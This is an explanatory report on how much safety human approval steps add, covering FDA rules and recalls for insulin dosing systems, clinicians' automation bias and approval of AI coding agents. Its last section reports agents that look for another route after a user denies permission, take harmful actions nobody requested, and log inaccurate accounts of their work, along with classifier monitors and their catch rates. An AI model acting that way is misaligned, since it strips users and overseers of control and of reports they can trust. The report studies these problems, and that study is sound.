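No trial can cover every combination of patient, meal, sensor error and pump fault, so FDA accepts simulations as a supplement to clinical or animal studies and sometimes as an alternative. A fully virtual test models the patient, sensor, algorithm and pump on a computer. Hardware-in-the-loop testing uses the real device to treat a simulated patient, which can reveal delays and mechanical limits that a fully virtual test would miss.

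The results depend on the simulated patient. Engineers often design a controller around a simple model of how the body responds to treatment. If they then test it on the same model, any wrong assumption will affect both the design and the test, and the controller will seem to work. FDA generally expects makers to test on a different, often more detailed model, and to compare that model's predictions with clinical or experimental data that they did not use to build it.

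Simulated patients cannot show how real users will behave. FDA notes that some mistakes people make with automation are hard to predict until they use the device in realistic conditions. It therefore recommends recording how users respond to faults during clinical studies, and says that some manufacturers may need to test usability during actual treatment.

The guidance leaves out two subjects that matter for a grading scheme. It does not cover how FDA classifies closed-loop devices, so it leaves open whether more automation should mean a higher class. It also gives no specific recommendations on machine learning. Instead, FDA tells makers to discuss their plans with the agency and asks them to describe the model, how they trained it and whether the data represent the intended patients. The guidance's detailed advice is about what surrounds the algorithm, such as sensors, limits, alarms and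 users.

### UpDoc and the dose that nobody reviews

UpDoc, which FDA cleared on December 23, 2025, is an app that gives dosing instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. The patient injects each dose without a clinician reviewing it. A clinician first enters a plan that includes the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rules for changing the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and past doses by typing or talking to the app. The software then applies the clinician's rules to set the new dose.

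UpDoc (2026) announced in June that its cleared product uses large language models to talk with patients. FDA's documents do not mention a language model, only a "Conversation Service". Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) therefore cautions that the announcement might be about a later clearance. The law firm Steptoe treats the announced product and the one in FDA's documents as the same, and explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

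FDA cleared UpDoc under an older regulation for calculators that predict lung function, which also covers drug dose calculators, rather than under either of the two insulin rules. Innolitics points out that this regulation has no detailed list of special controls, so UpDoc did not have to meet the advisory software rule's explicit requirement for clinical data. By contrast, FDA cleared a later version of Advisor Pro under both regulations. What a maker has to prove can therefore depend on which existing product it compares its own with.

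### Clearance without a clinical study

UpDoc tested the software, its cybersecurity and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely, but "no clinical testing was performed," according to FDA's published clearance summary. Advisor Pro had at least two small studies, even though a clinician reviewed all of its advice. In this case, FDA asked for less clinical evidence about the product with less human review, the opposite of what the grading rule would require.

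The likely explanation is that UpDoc used the 510(k) process. Its predicate, Hygieia's d-Nav, already calculated insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. NICE, which advises England's health service, describes d-Nav as adjusting doses weekly without a health professional's approval, and summarizes four studies of it with 611 adults in total. Muoio reports in *Hygieia's cloud-based insulin titration app wins 510(k) clearance* that one randomized trial included 181 people. So FDA had good reason to think software could adjust insulin this way.

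That evidence does not cover everything UpDoc changed. Patients entered their data into d-Nav with a keypad, and the service had a small team of health professionals. It raised doses at most once a week, while a clinician can let UpDoc raise them as often as every three days for some insulins. By default, each change can be up to 20%.

Suppose a patient on 20 units often skips injections but tells the app that they took them. Their glucose stays high, so the software keeps raising the dose. If every increase were 20%, the recommended dose after three weeks would be:

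every three days: 20 × 1.2⁷ ≈ 72 units

every week: 20 × 1.2³ ≈ 35 units

If the patient then started taking the full dose, 72 units could cause severe hypoglycemia. A limit on each change does not limit the total dose, but the clinician's maximum should stop the increases well before 72 units, provided the clinician has chosen it carefully.

### What the patient and the clinician can catch

If a patient says their glucose is 110 and the app records 210, the fixed algorithm will calculate a dose from the wrong number. Innolitics considers this the main risk of the design, because the language model can affect the dose through the facts it passes on, even if it never does the arithmetic. The patient is well placed to catch the error, because they know the real reading and can compare it with the history in the app. FDA's summary gives no figure for how often the app records something wrongly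 or how often patients notice.

The patient is less likely to catch a dose that is wrong for other reasons. The limit on each change reduces the harm from one error but also makes it harder to notice, because a mistaken increase might take the dose from 20 units to 24, which looks reasonable.

If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan does not cover, UpDoc locks and directs them to seek medical attention. This works only if the patient mentions the symptom and the software records it. The clinician can also see the patient's records, including the doses they say they took. The software prompts the clinician for a review after repeated dose reductions, which may mean that the patient keeps having low glucose. The summary describes no similar trigger for repeated increases.

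An earlier trial by UpDoc's founders gives some idea of how this arrangement works. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to an application on an Amazon smart speaker or to usual care for eight weeks. The application followed fixed rules and a clinician-approved plan. Thirteen of its 16 users reached their glucose goal, compared with 4 of 16 in usual care.

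The software changed doses an average of 7.3 times per person, compared with 1.6 times in usual care. Clinicians adjusted the plan for 4 of the 16 users, once each. Users had 11 mild episodes of low glucose, and the software responded to each by reducing the dose without a clinician's help. The usual-care group recorded 10 mild episodes. Nobody in either group had a severe episode, but the trial was far too small to measure how often those occur.

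These results suggest that the review step UpDoc removes was often not happening in usual care. Patients mostly stayed on the same dose until their next appointment, and for many of them that dose was too low. The trial cannot show whether a language model records what patients say as reliably as the earlier system did.

Steptoe expects later products to let the language model make more of the decision. UpDoc could not do this under its current change plan, because FDA requires any change made without a new submission to keep the dose calculation deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. The plan does let the company raise the highest dose a clinician can set and revise which symptoms count as signs of low glucose. Revising the symptoms could affect when the app holds back a dose increase, even though the calculation stayed the same.

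## What went wrong once the loop was closed

Insulin systems have continued to fail in use despite FDA's special controls. Recall notices describe faults in sensors, software and pumps, and clinical studies show how people reacted to systems that required too much of them. FDA grades recalls from class I, the most serious, to class III, the reverse of the order it uses for device classes.

### Wrong readings from sensors

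One of the most serious recent recalls involved a part that only measures glucose. On November 24, 2025, Abbott Diabetes Care told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they could give falsely low glucose readings. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. A person who believes such a reading may eat sugar they don't need, or skip or delay insulin.

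Consider the woman in the dinner example again. Her glucose is now 180 mg/dL, but her sensor shows 65. If she doses by hand, she takes 4.9 units for her 60 grams of carbohydrate instead of 7.2:

using the false reading: 60/10 + (65 − 120)/50 = 4.9 units

using her real glucose: 60/10 + (180 − 120)/50 = 7.2 units

The missing 2.3 units leave her at about 235 mg/dL instead of 120. If she also eats 15 grams of sugar to treat a low she doesn't have, she ends up at about 310. But if she uses injections, the long-acting insulin she took earlier keeps working whatever the sensor shows.

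An automatic controller would remove that protection. According to *What training and support do people need* (Lawton, Kyle and colleagues, 2025), Control-IQ reduces background insulin when it predicts glucose below about 113 mg/dL, and suspends it at 70. With the reading stuck at 65, it would give no background insulin until the fault ended. If her usual rate is 0.8 units an hour, she would miss 4.8 units in six hours. Pumps use only fast-acting insulin, so by then she would have little left in her body and could be at risk of ketoacidosis.

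A falsely high reading can do harm sooner. If she dosed by hand, the woman would take one dose that was too large. Control-IQ can give a correction dose once an hour when it predicts glucose above 180 mg/dL. It accounts for insulin already delivered, so it would not repeat the full correction every hour, but it would give more if the reading stayed high as that insulin wore off. Its sleep setting turns these corrections off, which limits the damage when she is least likely to notice.

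A blood meter is the backup whether a person or a controller acts on the sensor's readings. FDA tells patients to use one when the readings don't match their symptoms or expectations. But Abbott's sensors replace routine blood tests, so a user has to suspect a wrong reading before doing one. The injuries suggest that many people did not suspect one in time, even though a reading on a screen still leaves the person to decide what to do and do it.

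### Faults in software and pumps

Some faults are dangerous only because the software can give insulin by itself. In August 2025, Tandem began recalling Control-IQ+ software used with Dexcom's G7 sensor because a defect could trigger an unexpected automatic correction dose and cause hypoglycemia. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* lists the recall as class II, and RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026* counts 122,958 units. In advisory software, the same defect would have shown the user a wrong number, which they might have questioned.

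Safety checks can also fail by reacting to a problem that doesn't exist. Software in Tandem's Mobi pump could wrongly detect a motor failure, stop insulin delivery and cut the pump's communication with the glucose sensor and the phone app. The FDA classified the recall as class I in April 2026, and more than 17,700 pumps in the United States had the faulty software, according to Mugglehead's *FDA issues recall notice for Tandem Mobi insulin pumps*. Stopping is reasonable when the motor has failed, but an unnecessary stop exposes someone who depends on the pump to the danger the check should prevent.

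Other faults are mechanical, and automation can make them harder to see. In March 2026, Insulet recalled some Omnipod 5 Pods because a tear in the tubing could let insulin leak out. The company had received 18 reports of serious adverse events, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Insulin devices recalled over leak risk, reports of 'serious adverse events'* (2026). When glucose rises because of a leak, the controller commands more insulin, and some of that leaks too. The system can eventually alert the user that glucose has stayed high while automatic delivery was at its limit, but FDA notes that this alert does not detect the leak itself.

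A wider Omnipod recall followed in May. epocrates' *Omnipod Pod recall* (2026) warns doctors that the leak can occur without an alarm and lead to ketoacidosis. The recall included Omnipod DASH, which users control by hand, so the faulty tubing was dangerous with or without automated control.

Keeping a human step does not always help. In late 2023, Insulet warned that its Omnipod 5 phone app could drop a decimal point typed at the start of a number, turning 0.5 units into 5. The user still had to confirm the dose, but this would prevent a tenfold overdose only if they noticed the missing point. In another case, a Tandem user guide mistakenly told people to check that their infusion set was connected to the body instead of disconnected. FDA warned in its record of the January 2026 recall that following this instruction could deliver insulin unintentionally and cause low glucose.

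### Counting harm without counting users

Reports like these can show that a fault exists and how it hurts people. They are also good for finding rare faults, which a trial of a few hundred people could easily miss. But they cannot show how risky a product is without data on how many people used it and for how long.

The Abbott figures illustrate the difficulty. An earlier FDA notice, reproduced in the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*, listed 736 serious injuries as of November 14, 2025. Less than two months later, the total had grown by 124, while the number of deaths had not changed. Publicity may explain part of the increase, since a recall gives people a reason to connect an earlier illness with their sensor.

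About 60 of the injuries were in the United States, where the recall affected about 3 million sensors, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths*. That is one reported injury for every 50,000 sensors. The true rate could be higher, because many people never report an injury or never realize the sensor caused it. The figure also excludes people who noticed a wrong reading and did a blood test, so it doesn't show how often the human check worked.

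Comparing two recalls is no easier. In 2024, Abbott recalled other Libre 3 sensors for falsely high readings, the error that can lead to an insulin overdose. *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled* (epocrates, 2024) reported two injuries and no deaths. Only a small number of sensors had the fault, so these figures don't show that falsely high readings are safer than falsely low ones.

Abbott's totals combine people who dose by hand with people who use a controller, but a rule that grades systems by their human steps needs a comparison between the two groups. Suppose 600 injuries occurred among 900,000 people who dosed by hand, and 100 among 100,000 who used a controller. Manual dosing would account for six times as many injuries, but the injury rate would be 50% higher with a controller (1 per 1,000 people against 0.67). Controllers also keep the logs that FDA requires, so investigators may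 find it easier to trace an injury to a controller than to a dose that someone injected and forgot.

Trials avoid this problem because researchers know how long each person used the device. In *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* (Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues, 2019), the rate of severe high glucose fell from 0.89 episodes per 100 patient-days during a two-week manual phase to 0.71 during three months with automation. The number of episodes rose from 27 to 76 because the automated phase was longer. None of the 105 children had severe hypoglycemia in 13,738 patient-days, or about 38 person-years. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to Control-IQ, the true rate could still have been as high as 8 per 100 person-years.

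### Why early users left automatic mode

Many of the 670G's first users stopped letting it adjust their insulin, although it was supposed to reduce the work of managing diabetes. Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, followed 79 people aged 9 to 61. By 12 months, 26 of them (33%) had stopped using automatic mode. Sixteen of the 26 blamed problems with the sensor. Others had trouble getting supplies, feared low glucose, preferred injections or found the system impractical for sports.

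Younger users had similar difficulties. Berget and colleagues studied 92 children and young adults, with an average age of 16, and 28 of them (30%) gave up automatic mode within six months. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019) reports that the whole group used it 65.5% of the time in the first month and 51.2% by the sixth. Of the 28 who stopped, 21 also gave up wearing a glucose sensor, so they lost its readings too.

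One reason was that the 670G added some human steps while removing others. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* reports that users had to calibrate the sensor with a blood test two to four times a day. If they missed a calibration, or if glucose stayed high for too long, the pump could return to manual mode. In the trial by Forlenza and colleagues, each child's pump left automatic mode, for these or other reasons, an average of 5.8 times a week. Users therefore had to take over when the sensor was unreliable or the treatment was not working, which is when dosing by hand is hardest.

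At Boston Children's Hospital, 16 of 83 young patients stopped using the system within months, mainly because of calibrations and forced exits. Goodwin, one of the study's leaders, concluded that the technology required "a technically sophisticated patient or parent," according to the Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019). In the trial of 105 children, by contrast, nobody withdrew during the automated phase. Those families had regular visits and phone calls from the researchers, so the trial was a poor guide to how long people would use the system on their own.

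Later systems have mostly fixed this. In a direct comparison, the 780G kept glucose in range for longer and produced fewer alerts than the 670G, according to *New closed-loop insulin systems*. In *Transitioning to Omnipod 5®*, a study of adults, participants spent 90.9% of their time in automated mode over six months. One reason is that newer sensors need no routine calibration.

Some people still struggle to leave the software alone. Lawton and colleagues interviewed 22 adults who used Control-IQ, one of whom had 35 alarms in one day and nearly threw the system away. Others kept giving themselves small corrections out of decades of habit. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Nefs, 2022) describes users who enter carbohydrates they have not eaten to get more insulin. The controller treats the false entry as true, so its calculations and records are wrong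 from then on. Users may hide this from their doctors, so nobody knows how common it is.

### Whether people can still dose by hand

When a pump fails, its user has to take over tasks that the software may have done for years. *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems* found that some clinicians in England worried about this, because users might have to go back to older technology or to none at all. Nefs reports that some users forget key tasks or get worse at counting carbohydrates, and that some feel anxious about having to manage their glucose alone again.

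There is little direct evidence of lost skill. *Assessing Carbohydrate Counting Accuracy* cites a study in which one in five insulin pump users could not calculate a mealtime dose from their carbohydrates and glucose. This is worrying because pumps can fail, but the study does not show that automation caused the problem, since some of those users may never have learned the calculation.

*Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC Versus PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Beck and colleagues, 2020) reports a better test, an extension of the Control-IQ trial. After participants had used the controller for six months, the extension randomly assigned 54 of them to keep it and 55 to switch to software whose only action is to suspend insulin when it predicts low glucose. Over the next three months, time in range fell from 70.0% to 60.4% among those who switched, but only from 71.1% to 67.6% among those who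 kept the controller.

After six months of automation, people who switched from the controller returned to about the 61% at which the original Control-IQ group had started, and their time below 54 mg/dL was similar to that of people who kept it. If automation had badly damaged their skills, they should have ended up worse off than before they ever used the controller. But they still had a dose calculator and software that could stop insulin. The trial did not test whether they could manage with a syringe and a blood meter, or what happens after ten years of automation.

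The problem may be greater with the iLet, whose users don't work with carbohydrate ratios or background rates. Lurie Children's *The Insulin Only Bionic Pancreas Pivotal Trial* describes a short transition at the end of the device's main trial, when researchers randomly assigned participants to return to their usual treatment using either guidance from the iLet or their old doses. A controller that can supply current manual doses would make a breakdown easier to handle, especially for someone whose needs have changed since they last chose a dose themselves.

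### Systems that people built at home

Some people with diabetes closed the loop themselves before any company had approval to do it. Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and Scott Leibrand had a working system by the end of 2013. They and other volunteers published the design as OpenAPS in 2015, more than a year before FDA approved the 670G. Their software read a commercial sensor and controlled an older Medtronic pump, which accepted radio commands without properly checking who had sent them. Medtronic recalled pumps with this security weakness in 2019.

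The FDA had allowed those pumps onto the market on the understanding that a person would program them and decide each mealtime dose. The users removed that step without changing the pump. Many wanted relief from constant work. In *Why #WeAreNotWaiting*, a survey of people who used such systems, one adult wanted fewer round-the-clock demands and help with early-morning rises in glucose. A caregiver wanted a boy to be able to stay with friends while his family monitored him from a distance.

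In May 2019, the FDA warned patients against using devices it had not authorized for this purpose. It had received a report of a patient who combined a home-built dosing system with unauthorized software for reading a glucose sensor. The software repeatedly gave readings that were too high, so the dosing system delivered too much insulin, and the patient needed medical treatment. No manufacturer had tested that combination. The case showed that home-built systems could cause harm, but one report was not enough to tell whether they were more dangerous than dosing by hand.

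*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* followed users of Loop, another free program that people install themselves. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. Connection problems were the most common complaint, at 27% of reported issues. The study had no comparison group, and its participants were already managing their diabetes well. Of the 558 people in the analysis, 77 stopped sending data, and for 62 of those, nobody knows whether they had stopped using Loop.

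The CREATE trial in New Zealand, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, provided stronger evidence. Burnside and colleagues randomly assigned 97 children and adults with type 1 diabetes to an open-source system or to a pump and sensor without automated dosing. After 24 weeks, time in range was 14 percentage points higher with the open-source system, adjusted for differences between the groups. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis. But the researchers gave everyone in the open-source group the same standard setup, so the trial is better evidence for the algorithm than for people's ability to assemble a safe system on their own.

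In January 2023, FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, the nonprofit Tidepool's version of Loop, as a class II controller for people aged six and older with type 1 diabetes. Tidepool had supported its application with data from the observational study of home users. Its software now runs in twiist, the system that FDA cleared for type 2 diabetes in October 2026. An algorithm that patients had used without permission became a regulated product, and a company became responsible for testing it with particular pumps and sensors and for investigating complaints.

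The grading rule would have given the older pumps a low grade because they were designed for a person to control every dose, yet some users were running them automatically. FDA's ban on selling advisory software for automated dosing doesn't stop a customer from connecting it to something else. Similarly, users of AI agents can turn off approval prompts. A regulator could require makers to lock their products against such changes. A lock that held would have prevented the 2019 overdose, but it would also have kept early users from the kind of automation that later did well in the CREATE trial.

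## How much safety a human check adds

Making an approval step mandatory is worthwhile only if reviewers catch enough errors to justify the delays and mistakes the step adds. How many they must catch depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm each error does.

### A model of one check

Suppose a system produces n outputs. A fraction e of them are wrong, and each wrong output that takes effect does an amount of harm h. A reviewer stops a share c of the errors, which is the catch rate. The check also does some harm of its own, because it delays good outputs and because reviewers sometimes replace a right output with a wrong one. Averaged over all outputs, call this harm m. The expected harm is then:

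with the check: n(e(1 − c)h + m)

without the check: neh

Across n outputs, the check prevents n × e × c × h of harm and causes n × m, so removing it lowers total harm whenever m is greater than e × c × h. The table shows four invented cases, each with 10,000 outputs and m = 0.2.

| Case | Error rate (e) | Catch rate (c) | Harm per error (h) | Harm with the check | Harm without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
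| Good reviewer | 1% | 90% | 100 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Poor reviewer | 1% | 10% | 100 | 11,000 | 10,000 |
| Good reviewer, better software | 0.1% | 90% | 100 | 2,100 | 1,000 |
| Poor reviewer, worse consequences | 1% | 10% | 1,000 | 92,000 | 100,000 |

In the first two cases, the check is worth keeping if the reviewer catches more than 20% of errors. In the third, the reviewer is as good as before, but the software makes so few errors that the check does more harm than good. In the fourth, even a poor reviewer is worth having because each error does so much damage.

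The model simplifies in several ways. It treats all errors as equally harmful, although a reviewer may catch the obvious ones and miss the worst. It keeps the catch rate fixed, although reviewers may catch fewer errors as they tire. It also compares the check with no check at all, although a developer could often replace it with another safeguard.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

To measure a catch rate, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves. Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least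 experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Teaching doctors about AI does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

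In the trial, physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, versus 76.1%. Only half of the cases had planted errors, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large as these averages. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the advice helped overall.

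There is mixed evidence that doctors catch more errors when software shows its reasons, an assumption behind FDA's fourth criterion for decision support software. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested citations as a form of explanation. They asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical texts and cites what it finds. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could change their own.

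In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. The gap is large, though the numbers are small. Citations were still useful on the whole, because they also persuaded physicians to accept correct answers.

### When the reviewer rejects good advice

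The CORA study also makes it possible to estimate the harm that a check does. Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with CORA's help, a clear benefit. However, the published counts imply that CORA's own answer was right in 87.5% of the same decisions:

| Physician's final answer | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 31 |
| Wrong | 67 | 61 |

The physicians gave the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, a catch rate of 34%. But they gave a wrong answer 67 times when CORA was right. If they had accepted all of CORA's answers, they would have been wrong 92 times instead of 128. Counting each wrong answer as one unit of harm, ech is 31/736, or about 0.04 per decision, and m is 67/736, or about 0.09.

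This does not mean that dermatologists should approve whatever such a program suggests. These were errors on test questions, and with real patients the 31 that the dermatologists caught might have been more harmful than the 67 they introduced. The comparison may also overstate CORA's accuracy, because the questions came from public tests that its language model could have seen in training. On a separate set of open-ended questions based on newer case reports, a version of CORA using a model from the same family answered 62.2% correctly.

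Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with more realistic cases in *First, do NOHARM*. They gave 101 US physicians six cases each, based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician wrote treatment plans for two cases with conventional resources, two with a chatbot running GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked, in varying order. Physicians' plans were better when they had access to AI, but still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone.

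One reason was that physicians often left out good recommendations from the chatbot. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their actual plans or the chatbot's, so the physicians also knew things the chatbot missed. The researchers scored plans against specialists' ratings and did not follow any patients.

Across the AI systems in the study, more than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test that the patient needed. A person who approves or rejects each item on a list can easily overlook something that was left off it. An approval step may therefore do more to prevent wrong actions than to prevent omissions.

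### When patients use chatbots themselves

Members of the public benefited even less from chatbots. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use at home. Participants read medical scenarios, named conditions that might explain the symptoms and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

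When the researchers gave the chatbots the full scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the comparison group, who had no assigned chatbot. The chatbots alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the comparison group.

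The transcripts help explain the gap. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66–73% of conversations, partly because participants left out important details. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants also often failed to pick the right suggestion. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of those were correct.

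These people had to supply the information the output depended on as well as check it, like an insulin user announcing a meal. Removing them would not have brought real patients up to 94.9%, because a chatbot cannot know about a stiff neck that nobody mentions. The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are old models now, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But the study shows that a chatbot's accuracy on its own can be a poor guide to what happens when a patient uses it.

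### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer's catch rate may also fall over time if the software does most of the work. In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can highlight possible polyps, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues that measured how well doctors did without this help. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that after the doctors' centers introduced AI, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

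The study compared different periods without random assignment, so the patients or the doctors' workload could also have changed. A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

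| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but didn't clearly improve or damage their skill afterward. Results varied a lot between individual doctors. Six of the 13 found fewer polyps at the end than at the start, and five found more.

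Pedersen and colleagues point out that the earlier study measured unassisted examinations while doctors were using AI for other patients, whereas theirs measured performance after AI was gone. Doctors may therefore become less attentive while they expect help and recover once they know it has gone. The Norwegian result, much like the insulin trial in which people gave up their controllers, is reassuring about a permanent switch back to manual work. It is less reassuring about a reviewer who relies on software every day and has to notice its rare errors.

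### How people approve an AI agent's actions

AI agents ask for approval much more often than medical software does. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of these permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As in the loan example, we can infer little about the catch rate from a high approval rate alone, since most of the commands were probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they seem willing to disagree when they have something substantial to read.

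To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

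Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89.0%). Human reviewers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so using both checks would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in showing that the product can safely interrupt users less often. The testers worked in an artificial environment, and people might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic does not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this test, so the comparison covers c but not m. But the testers caught so few dangerous commands that real users could catch several times as many and still miss most of them.

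Anthropic's data from real use are less conclusive. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

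Many users had already stopped approving each action before auto mode became the default. An earlier Anthropic report, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that people let Claude Code run without manual approval more often as they gained experience. New users did so in about 20% of sessions and very experienced users in more than 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

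Experienced users may therefore be moving from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This could be a sensible use of their attention. But Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so some of these users may just have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. The figures also don't show whether their interruptions caught errors.

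When approval fails, users can lose work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information to judge the action. Like the reports of sensor injuries, these reports leave out the errors that a human check caught.

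### What makes a check real

A reviewer needs enough time to examine an output. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. It warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of trust. A developer who makes an agent ask for approval less often because users approved its past requests could therefore be relying on approvals given without real review.

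Reviewers also need to know what an action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most common approval prompts, which ask about single commands, carry the least information. A prompt may show only a short instruction to run a script, so a user who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains. Prompts that show the exact changes to a file, or the whole plan, give the user more information but are rarer.

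But more information does not always lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, one participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. Ten of 12 attempts at another task, comparing the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets, ended with a wrong answer.

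The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. A developer who judged the display by users' confidence would have thought it a success. The study had so few participants that the researchers could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy.

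The checker's skill matters too, as the mammogram study shows. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that even experts rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their expertise, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. People often use agents for this kind of work, so the users who most need help may be the least able to check the agent's work.

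A reviewer must also be able to refuse, and the refusal must prevent the action. European data protection guidelines already expect reviewers to have the authority to change a decision. Agents add a technical difficulty because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes, they look for another way to complete a task after a user denies permission. Refusing to let an agent delete a folder achieves nothing if the agent then empties the folder with a different command.

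Finally, a reviewer can handle only so many requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe, because a tired reviewer may approve a harmful request. Suppose an agent plans 300 actions, three of them harmful. If it asks about all 300 and its user catches 10% of the harmful ones, the user stops 0.3 harmful actions on average. Suppose instead that it asks only about the 20 that look riskiest, which include two of the harmful ones. If the user, with fewer requests to review, catches 60% of those, the average rises to 1.2. One harmful action goes ahead without review, but the user stops four times as many. The gain depends on how well the developer can identify risky actions.

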